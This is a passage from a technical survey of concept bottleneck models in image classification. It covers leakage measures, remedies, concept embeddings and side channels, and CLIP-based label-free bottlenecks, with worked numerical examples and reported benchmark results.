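In the tumour example, suppose half the patients have high-grade tumours and half of those tumours have spread. A quarter of all patients then need intensive treatment, so $H(y)$ = 0.81 bits. Knowing the true grade determines the treatment for low-grade patients, but high-grade patients still have a 50% chance of needing intensive treatment. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true grade provides 0.31 bits. The predicted value distinguishes all three rows of the table, so it provides the full 0.81 bits. The score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62.

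For leakage between concepts, they first put the mutual information of two concepts on a scale from 0 to 1, by computing $r(a, b) = I(a, b) / \sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. They then compare how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

The subtraction matters because some concepts, such as yellow crowns and yellow bodies, tend to occur together. A dependence between two predicted concepts counts as leakage only when it is stronger than the dependence between their annotations.

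Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single number for the whole bottleneck. It is the information that the predicted concepts add about the label for someone who already knows all the true ones:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

For the tumours this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. The two approaches can disagree when there are several concepts. If the value for "high-grade" also encoded a second named concept that helps to predict the treatment, both of Parisini and colleagues' scores would rise, but Makonnen and colleagues' measure would stay at zero because the true value of the second concept is already known.

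Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing the two classifiers' errors. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in. But it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

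Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on more realistic tasks, including classifying birds and skin lesions. They corrected every concept in many CBMs and measured how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. In eight test settings, the correlation between this shortfall and the label-leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

A model can leak even when its concept accuracy is perfect. Two of their models, trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, predicted every concept and every label correctly. After full correction, the first kept its accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. The only difference in training was that the concept loss had a tenth of the weight in the second model. A bad response to correction is therefore a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary CBM, but Parisini and colleagues stress that a good response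 doesn't rule it out.

Their experiments also identified several causes. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they can carry more extra information. A simple label predictor can also cause leakage. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor can't express, the encoder compensates by distorting the concept values. Using a simpler predictor increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, so a label predictor that is easier to read can make the concept values less trustworthy. Giving more weight to the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight could make the model fail to learn the label.

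### Three remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. Both 0.9 and 0.7 become 1, so the tumour model's label predictor no longer receives information about whether the cancer has spread. Mahinpei and colleagues compared rounded and graded values on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again classifying each digit as odd or even. Each concept was meaningless, recording only which side of a random boundary an image fell on.

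| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy with graded values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Graded values always revealed more, but a hundred yes-or-no values still allowed 78.3% accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues interpret this as weaker leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that a CBM with rounded concepts and independent training has no leakage by construction, and their scores for such models were close to zero. The disagreement is largely about definitions. A hundred yes-or-no answers can describe an image in detail even if all of them are true, and leakage in the narrower sense includes only information beyond the true values. Rounded values can leak in that sense too, through mistakes. If an encoder always wrongly reports a red belly for one species, a label predictor trained on its outputs can learn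 to recognise the species by that mistake. Independent training prevents this because the label predictor never sees the mistakes during training.

Rounding also discards honest uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. And it creates a problem with related concepts. Suppose a belly is equally likely to be red or brown. If the model draws the two answers separately, it will report both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit Havasi and colleagues (2022) with introducing CBMs that pass on only yes-or-no values, along with an autoregressive version that takes account of such connections. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the concepts before it:

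$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

A model that predicts concepts in a chain can give "brown" a probability near zero once it has predicted "red". Parisini and colleagues expect this to reduce leakage between concepts, because the model can represent the true connections between them explicitly. They add that it doesn't stop leakage about the label unless the values are also rounded. However, the model must compute the concepts one after another, and an early mistake affects everything after it.

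Almudévar and colleagues keep graded values but penalize surplus information. They argue that an ordinary CBM has no real bottleneck, because training makes each value predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, in principle even the entire image. Their minimal CBM adds a term that reduces $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that value $z_j$ carries about the image beyond the true concept. In practice, this term is the squared distance between $z_j$ and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If one species has a value of 3.5 and another has 2.5, both are pulled towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the values, which hides small differences. A user can correct a concept by entering 3 or −3, without the percentiles that Koh and colleagues needed.

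The penalty can't remove all leakage when the image leaves a concept in doubt. If a concept has probability $p$, the value with the smallest expected squared distance from its target is $3(2p - 1)$, which is 2.4 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.2 for 0.7. The difference in the tumour example would remain if it reflected real doubt about the grade, though the noise would blur it. Where the penalty succeeds, the label predictor can use only the named concepts, so accuracy has to fall if the list is incomplete.

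### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from this problem. Complete concept sets are rare, he argues, because annotations are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything that a future task will need. When the set is incomplete, a CBM without leakage can't be accurate, and people who have to choose between accuracy and interpretability tend to choose accuracy. Parisini and colleagues start from the same fact but advise first testing whether the true concepts can predict the label. If they can't, and no more annotations are available, the task isn't suitable for a concept-based model.

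Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to control the extra information instead of removing it. He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part $\bar{C}_i$ for the concept itself, which a correction replaces, and a remainder $R_i$, which a correction leaves alone. Two conditions must hold, where $R$ stands for all the remainders together and $-i$ for every concept except $i$:

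$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The left condition, sufficiency, means that the remainders contain all the image's information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. The right condition, localization, means that what a concept contributes to the label is contained in the part that a correction replaces.

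The tumour model could meet both conditions by recording whether the cancer has spread in a separate unnamed number, 1 if it has and 0 if it has not. Its score might be 4 × "high-grade" + 4 × spread − 6. If the cancer has not spread, confirming the grade by changing "high-grade" from 0.7 to 1 would then raise the probability of intensive treatment from 4% to 12%, instead of from 12% to 98%.

To encourage this, he adds a loss under full intervention:

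$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right]$$

For each training example, the label predictor runs a second time with every concept set to its true value, and training penalizes any error in the predicted label. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing this loss achieves sufficiency. He does not prove one of those assumptions, localization, but hypothesizes that it holds because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where its true value always appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In support, he applied the loss to an ordinary network, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values during the second run. Although no concept loss was applied to those units, they learned to predict their concepts with an average ROC AUC of 0.81, and correcting them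 improved the species predictions.

The main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent CBM with a hybrid model. The hybrid model had 500 unnamed activations alongside the named concepts and was trained with the new loss.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid model with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average ROC AUC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

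With the new loss, correcting concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy further, which it had not done without the loss. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five inputs had the largest weights for each species in the linear label predictors of the hybrid and the independent CBM. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, although the hybrid's predictor had 522 inputs. Two independent CBMs with different random starting weights shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the loss shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

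Experiments on four other sets of images and concepts gave similar results for models that keep their extra information after a correction. The loss helped less in models where corrections overwrite that information. On animal photographs with nine of 85 attributes, joint CBMs without a side channel became more accurate than independent ones, but the first corrections reduced their accuracy.

### Do the measures capture what critics mean?

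These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are weaker evidence about interpretability. Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if its output can be traced completely to the concept values the user sees, and none of the three measures tests this.

Concept accuracy can't test for leakage, as the two models of three-dimensional shapes showed. It is even less informative in the hybrid, because the extra information is passed alongside the concept values and needn't affect them. If correcting the concepts improves the predictions, the label predictor uses the concepts, but it may also use much other information.

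The comparison of weights seems more relevant, but it only ranks them. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1, while 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.05. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, but if every input equals 1, the concepts add 5 to the score and the unnamed activations add 25. Concept values also lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed activations are unconstrained, so a small weight can multiply a large number. A more direct test would keep one photograph's concept values, substitute another's unnamed activations, and count how often the predicted species changes.

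The accuracy figures suggest that it would change often. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, yet the hybrid's accuracy at identifying birds was 25.7 percentage points higher. The independent CBM therefore failed to identify the bird from the concepts alone in at least that share of the photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's answers, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is the better choice. This confuses explaining why a bird is a black tern with explaining why the model classified it as one. The yes-or-no concepts in an independent CBM may not be enough to explain the first, but they completely account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong. A user of the hybrid can't tell whether a given answer came from the concepts or from the other 500 numbers. But he is right that critics have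 often called leaky models uninterpretable without naming a test that could prove them wrong.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gap comes from missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained a more flexible label predictor on the true values of 22 CUB concepts, and it identified 83.6% of the birds. If the two sets of concepts are comparable, most of the independent CBM's errors came from wrongly predicted concepts or from its linear label predictor. Users can see and correct wrong concepts, and a designer can replace the label predictor, without opening a side channel.

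Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts and may make corrections unreliable on unfamiliar data, but treats these as general problems of neural networks and leaves them aside. That may be reasonable for a bird-naming app. In the tumour example, though, even a model with only benign leakage would base its recommendation partly on a guess about whether the cancer has spread. If the doctor knew from a scan that the guess was wrong, she would have no named value to correct.

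## From 2022: concept embeddings and side channels

A CBM without leakage loses accuracy when its concept set is incomplete, so researchers looked for ways to pass more information to the label predictor while keeping the named concepts. Some replaced each concept's single number with a vector, called a concept embedding. Others added a side channel, a route to the label predictor that bypasses the named concepts.

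### A pair of vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the image for each concept $i$. The vector $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ represents the concept as present and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ represents it as absent. A small scoring function takes both and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

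$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^{-}$$

A linear label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. On CUB, each vector has 16 entries, so the predictor receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts.

Suppose that for one photograph of a yellow warbler, the concept "mostly yellow" has the vector (2, 1) when present and (−1, 0) when absent, and the model predicts a probability of only 0.1 that it is present. The mixture is (−0.7, 0.1). If the label predictor's weights for "yellow warbler" are 1 and 2, the concept adds −0.5 to the score. If a user sees that the bird is yellow and sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 1) and the concept adds 4.

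The vectors for present and absent both depend on the photograph, so another yellow bird might have (2, −1) as its vector for present. After the same correction, the concept would add 0 to that bird's warbler score. A plain CBM would give both birds the value 1, but their concept embeddings would still differ after the correction.

### Random corrections during training

The mixture causes a problem in training. If a concept is present but its predicted probability is 0.1, the label error adjusts the "absent" vector nine times as strongly as the "present" vector. Information about a yellow bird then ends up mostly in the "not yellow" vector, and a later correction discards that vector.

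Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore replace each predicted probability with the true value at random during training, about a quarter of the time. When the probability is set to 1, the error in predicting the label adjusts only the vector that represents the concept as present. Models trained this way responded much better to corrections but were slightly less accurate before any correction. Raising the replacement rate above about one in four brought little further benefit.

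The same random replacements helped plain CBMs a little on CUB but harmed them when the concept set was incomplete. A plain CBM has no second vector to improve, so the replacements may only train its label predictor to depend less on each concept.

### Accuracy and response to correction

The hybrid model in this comparison has the same named concepts as a plain CBM, plus enough unnamed units to match the size of the concept embedding model. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

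| Task | Ordinary network | CBM with yes-or-no values | CBM with graded values | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB birds | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA faces | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

In XOR, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but no linear label predictor can compute it from them. In Dot, there are two hidden arrows, and the concepts indicate which side of a fixed line each one points to. The label is whether the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Even the best possible label predictor could reach only 75% from the true concepts, so the 97.1% must have depended on information that the concepts lack. In CelebA, the label is a combination of eight facial attributes, but the models had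 annotations for only six of them.

Concept embeddings were not clearly more accurate than unnamed units. The hybrid's accuracy on CUB was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.3% to 77.7%. In a separate test with 28 of the bird concepts, the hybrid reached 77.2% and the concept embedding model 76.8%. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline on CUB, since Koh and colleagues had trained one that reached 82.5%.

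The two designs differed much more in how they responded to correction. Corrections barely changed the hybrid's accuracy, and after several corrections it was less accurate than even the plain CBMs. The concept embedding model improved substantially. On CelebA it ended up far more accurate than the plain CBMs, but on CUB, where the concept set is complete, plain CBMs with joint or independent training generally improved more.

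Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also entered wrong concept values on purpose. Plain CBMs quickly lost accuracy, while the concept embedding model tolerated a few mistakes. The researchers suggest this is because the wrong vector still carries useful information about the label. If so, the vector for "not yellow" represents much besides the absence of yellow.

### When the label predictor ignores the concepts

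The hybrid responds weakly because the label loss rewards correct labels regardless of how the label predictor reaches them. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which one unnamed unit encodes the label and a linear label predictor can put all its weight on that unit. The concept loss keeps the concept predictions accurate, but correcting them does not change the predicted label. The same can happen with residual connections, which pass the label predictor an unconstrained representation of the input.

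A model may also use its side channel when the concept set is complete. Suppose the label is the XOR of two concepts, and an unnamed unit $z$ is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The score $c_1 + c_2 - 2z - 0.5$ is then positive exactly when the label is "yes". The unit adds no information beyond the concepts, but it lets a linear label predictor compute XOR, which it can't do from the two concepts alone.

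Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing the side channel's value for each input with its average distribution over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \Pr[y_x = \bar{y}_x]$$

Here $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ is the prediction with the side channel disabled. If the four combinations in XOR are equally common, $z$ is 1 a quarter of the time. With $z$ drawn at random in that proportion, the most likely answer changes only when both concepts are present, from "no" to "yes", so the score is 0.75.

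The measurement is uncertain when the test set is small. For 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of ±2 percentage points, but the inequality they use gives about ±4.3.

They also use the idea as a training penalty, proportional to the difference between the model's output probabilities with and without the side channel. A larger penalty makes the model depend more on the concepts but usually reduces its accuracy. They report that leading models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, and that the penalty made them substantially less dependent and easier to correct. Kalampalikis and colleagues also restrict their model's side channel so that predictions depend mainly on concepts, and report accuracy close to an ordinary network's even when concepts are missing.

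Debot and Marra argue that limiting the side channel is a stricter goal than encouraging a model to use its concepts, because a model can use both its concepts and the side channel. They classify concept embedding models as side-channel models.

A model with a readable label predictor can still make predictions that people can't fully explain. In Concept Memory Reasoner, the side channel picks one of several learned logic rules, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. People can read the rule but can't see why the side channel picked it.

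### Uncertainty, energy and unfamiliar images

Later designs changed how a model represents concepts or how it learns from corrections. In 2023, Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept as a normal distribution over vectors. A wide distribution can indicate uncertainty about a concept, for example when a bird's wing is hidden.

Energy-based CBMs, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, use a number called energy that is low when two things fit together. They compute it for each pair among the image, the concepts and the label, then search for the concepts and label that give the lowest weighted sum of the three energies.

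IntCEM (2023) extends the random corrections of concept embedding models. It learns which concept a person should correct next while it learns to predict, and it trains on sequences of corrections so that each one improves the predicted label as much as possible.

MixCEM (2025) addresses images unlike the training data, for which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can harm corrections. Misleading information stays in a concept's embedding vector even after a user enters the right value. MixCEM learns to use the image-specific part of the vector only when the image seems similar to the training data, and otherwise relies on vectors that are the same for every image.

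### Robots with unfamiliar feet

Comparing these designs on real data is difficult because nobody knows exactly which concepts are missing. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generated pictures of two kinds of fictional robot, distinguished by a known rule based on body parts such as the mouth and feet. One concept set had seven concepts, including whether the feet were pointy. The other replaced that concept with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training pictures. The test pictures had ten foot shapes, so the second set had no concept describing the feet of 40% of the robots.

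The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, before and after true corrections to the robots whose predicted label seemed likely to change. An ordinary network reached 88%.

| Model | Seven concepts, before | After | Missing foot shapes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
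| Energy-based CBM | 87.3 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

With the seven concepts, the plain CBM improved the most from correction and ended with the highest accuracy. When foot shapes were missing, concept embeddings kept most of their accuracy, but no design outperformed the ordinary network.

The concept embeddings contained the missing information. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet, and it could tell pointy feet from flat ones at least 99% of the time. A classifier trained on familiar feet was right only 30 to 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, so it made little use of the information.

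The probabilistic CBM has a different weakness. When a user corrects a concept, the model inserts a learned vector for "present" or "absent". It learns these vectors by matching them to its concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise knees, the vectors for "knees" and "no knees" are almost identical. The correction then removes information from the image and adds almost nothing. Concept embeddings avoid this because training with random corrections adjusts both vectors to reduce the error in predicting the label.

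The energy-based CBM predicts the label from the image until someone makes a correction, then switches to the concept values. With the seven concepts, correcting one concept per robot reduced the model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, and accuracy improved only after many corrections. Learning the incomplete concepts also damaged the model's representation of the image. Without that part of the training, its accuracy before any corrections was 8 points higher.

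Skirzyński and colleagues also computed Parisini and colleagues' two leakage scores for the models with missing foot shapes, though from only one training run:

| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's scores are near zero because its concept values don't need to carry extra information when the model predicts the label directly from the image. The scores measure only what passes through the concepts, so they miss this direct path, which is the largest side channel in the comparison. One run is also not enough to rank concept embeddings against the probabilistic CBM.

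A second task favoured all the concept-based designs over an ordinary network. The models had to decide whether Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts for the rows, columns and blocks, and could leave uncertain boards to a person. With a target of 99% accuracy on the boards they decided, the plain and probabilistic CBMs each decided about 80% of the boards, concept embeddings 73%, the energy-based CBM 53% and the ordinary network 3%. The plain CBM did as well as any of its successors on this task, where the concepts completely determine the label.

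### Are concept embeddings still readable?

Critics object that a person can't read a concept embedding. In a plain CBM with a linear label predictor, a weight of 2 on "mostly yellow" has a clear meaning. In a concept embedding model, the weights apply to the 16 unnamed entries of each vector. Kalampalikis and colleagues also mention the concern that such models may inherently leak.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reply that the explanation is the list of concept probabilities, as in a plain CBM, so users don't have to read the vectors. The probabilities were about equally accurate in all their concept-based models. They add that the whole vector is trained on the concept's annotations, unlike the unnamed units of a hybrid.

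"Concept Embedding Models" tested whether its vectors represent their concepts by grouping photographs by the vector for one concept and checking whether the photographs in each group had the same label for that concept. On CUB, concept embeddings scored 86.1% and plain CBMs about 81%. But an ordinary network with no concept training scored 82.1%, so a high score doesn't show that a model is interpretable. The test also doesn't measure what other information a vector contains.

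Their other results suggest that a concept's vector contains a great deal of information beyond the concept itself. Photographs with similar vectors for "white wings" tended to show the same species. A linear classifier could use the vectors of 28 concepts to predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. Always answering "absent" would score about 90% if these concepts are as rare as CUB's usually are. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret the classifier's accuracy as a sign that the vectors are meaningful, but critics call information about unlisted concepts leakage.

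The reply therefore justifies only part of what users might conclude. The probabilities show which concepts the model detected, and a user can usefully correct them. But they don't fully explain the label, because the label predictor also receives the vectors. The two yellow birds in the example above could have identical probabilities for every concept and still get different labels, and the user wouldn't be able to see why.

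## From 2022: bottlenecks built without concept labels

The CBMs described so far learn from training images annotated with concepts. Annotating CUB's 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes takes about 3.7 million judgements. Annotating ImageNet's 1.2 million training images with 4,505 concepts would take more than five billion. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, named this labelling work as one of the main obstacles to using CBMs in practice. They and several other groups replaced most or all of the annotation with CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021.

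### How CLIP scores a phrase

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, often 512. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings. The score of a phrase $t$ for an image $x$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

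$$\text{score}(x, t) = \frac{E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t)}{\lVert E_I(x) \rVert\, \lVert E_T(t) \rVert}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a zebra photograph's embedding were (0.6, 0.8). If "striped" were at (0.8, 0.6) and "metallic" at (0.8, −0.6), their scores would be 0.96 and 0. Computing these scores doesn't require anyone to label photographs as striped. But the scores are not probabilities, and CLIP compares each phrase with the whole image without locating anything in it.

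### Three ways to fill the bottleneck

Yuksekgonul and colleagues start with a trained network and leave it unchanged. Each concept gets a direction $c_i$ in the network's activations $f(x)$, and its value is the projection onto that direction:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

With activations (2, 1) and the direction (3, 4), the value is 10/25, or 0.4. A sparse linear label predictor, whose weights users can edit, then computes the label from these values. The direction can be a CAV, trained on 50 pairs of images that may come from a different collection. If the network is CLIP's image network, the direction can instead be the embedding of a phrase. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations such as "a cat has whiskers".

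On CUB, the bottleneck reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, it reached 52.0% with 170 labelled concepts and 60.0% with 527 ConceptNet phrases, compared with 70.1% for the original network. A hybrid version, which adds a second predictor that takes all the activations as input, reached 69.1%. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) object in *Language in a Bottle* that adding this side channel effectively combines a CBM with an ordinary classifier.

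Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CLIP only as a teacher, so their method works with any trained image network. It has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists each class's most important features, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP scores low throughout the training images, and phrases too similar to a class name. Without the last filter, an explanation could amount to "this is a cat because it is a cat".
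3. A new layer, with one linear unit per phrase, learns to imitate CLIP's scores.
4. A linear label predictor learns from these units, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

In the third step, let $q_i$ list the outputs of unit $i$ for all training images and $p_i$ list CLIP's scores for its phrase. After rescaling both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximizes

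$$\text{sim}_i = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot p_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3 \rVert\, \lVert p_i^3 \rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry. A value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays 1, so the images that match the phrase best count most. Oikarinen and colleagues then discard every unit whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

"Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models" describes its model as the first CBM to scale to ImageNet. With 4,505 concepts, the model was 72.0% accurate there, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB it reached 74.3%, far above the post-hoc CBM, but this comparison is misleading because the post-hoc CBM paper reports 61.2% accuracy for the original bird network and the label-free paper reports 76.7%, though both take the network from the same public source. Each bottleneck is 2.4 points less accurate than the original network as reported in its own paper.

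Yang and colleagues' method, LaBo, chooses from a much larger pool. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model cuts them into short phrases. From the candidates $S_y$ for class $y$, LaBo selects a fixed number of phrases $C_y$ that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{F}(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

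The first term is higher for phrases that single out a few classes. LaBo averages CLIP's scores for a phrase over each class's images, converts the averages into shares $p$ that add up to one, and computes $D = \sum p \log p$. With three classes, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.64, while equal shares give −1.10. The second term, computed from the similarity $\phi$ between phrases, is high when every candidate resembles at least one selected phrase. This makes LaBo less likely to select ten descriptions of the same beak.

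LaBo feeds CLIP's scores for the selected phrases directly into a linear label predictor, whose starting weights favour the phrases written for each class. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was 63.4% accurate with one training image per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. With all the training images, the linear classifier was more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 85.7% for LaBo. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reports an accuracy of 84.0% for LaBo on ImageNet. LaBo used a larger CLIP network than the label-free model, so its lead over that model is only weak evidence about the choice of concepts.

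### Discovering first, naming afterwards

All three methods start with a list of words, but the network may be unable to recognise the concepts on it. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, using a large general collection of unlabelled photographs. Each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary has the same number of dimensions as a CLIP embedding, so the method can compare it with the embeddings of 20,000 common English words and name it after the closest one. A sparse linear classifier then predicts labels from the named directions. The same bottleneck can be used for ImageNet, scene classification and other tasks, and only the classifier needs retraining.

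Some names fitted well. For example, the direction named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species in several collections. In a user study, people found the images for a direction more consistent than those for CLIP's own units. But each direction is named after the closest word in the vocabulary, even if no word suits it, and the images were less consistent when the match was poor. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts directions first, but has a multimodal language model describe them and score the descriptions.

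### Random words

High accuracy does not show that machine-made concepts are good ones. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, credit Yan and colleagues (2023) and Shang and colleagues (2024) with showing that random concepts can preserve high accuracy if there are enough of them. In their own test, Wang and Paschke joined one to five random dictionary words into phrases such as "river bright stone" and used CLIP's scores for these phrases as the bottleneck. With 64 such phrases, a model classified CIFAR-10's photographs into ten classes with 90% accuracy.

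Let $z$ be an image's embedding, with $d$ numbers, and let the rows of the table $C$ be the embeddings of $R$ phrases. The concept scores $s = Cz$ give $R$ linear equations in the $d$ unknown entries of $z$. If $d$ of the phrase embeddings are linearly independent, the scores determine $z$, so a linear label predictor on the scores can reproduce any linear classifier on the original embedding.

Suppose $d = 2$, with the phrase "river" at (1, 1) and "handle" at (1, −1). Their scores are $s_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - z_2$. If the best classifier for "cat" computes $3z_1 + z_2$, the label predictor gets the same result from $2s_1 + s_2$. The explanation would then attribute the label "cat" to "river" and "handle", with "river" weighted twice as heavily.

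Wang and Paschke's proposition is that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the embedding, one can very probably still separate them using random concepts, provided the number of concepts grows in proportion to $d$. Fewer concepts are sometimes enough. CIFAR-10 needed only 64 phrases with a 512-number embedding, probably because its ten classes are very different and therefore easy to separate.

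Their remedy replaces the single bottleneck with a tree. They average the CLIP embeddings of each class's images and group similar classes, so the first split might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs. Each split has its own small set of phrases, which it uses to give each branch a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction. In one case the model confused a parking meter with a reel. The three steps had probabilities of 100%, 69% and 99%, so a user could see that the uncertainty arose at the second step.

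With random phrases, each of the $m$ branching points needs its own set of about $d$, or $md$ in total. Meaningful phrases should need far fewer, because "has wheels" can separate a whole group of classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent when all the bottlenecks for a task have the same total number of phrases:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 60 phrases | CUB, 400 phrases | ImageNet, 1,000 phrases |
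|---|---|---|---|
| Single bottleneck, random phrases | 89.2 | 52.2 | 72.8 |
| Single bottleneck, LaBo's phrases | 90.9 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Tree, random phrases | 76.5 | 47.1 | 69.6 |
| Tree, meaningful phrases | 91.6 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Linear classifier on the embedding | 94.6 | 71.7 | 73.0 |

On ImageNet, where the phrases outnumber the 512 dimensions, a single bottleneck is barely more accurate with meaningful phrases than with random ones. On birds, meaningful phrases add 13 points. LaBo's ImageNet accuracy is therefore not evidence that its label predictor uses the meaning of its phrases, although the random-phrase result doesn't prove that the predictor ignores it.

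The tree makes random phrases less effective, but they can still work. On ImageNet, the tree lost only 3.3 points with them. On CIFAR-10, the tree was about as accurate as the single bottleneck when each of its four branching points received as many random phrases as the single bottleneck had in total.

### Two linear layers in a row

Tapli and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of the network's layers. In the label-free CBM, one linear layer $W_c$ computes the concepts and another, $W_f$, computes the label. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

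$$W_f\,(W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x)$$

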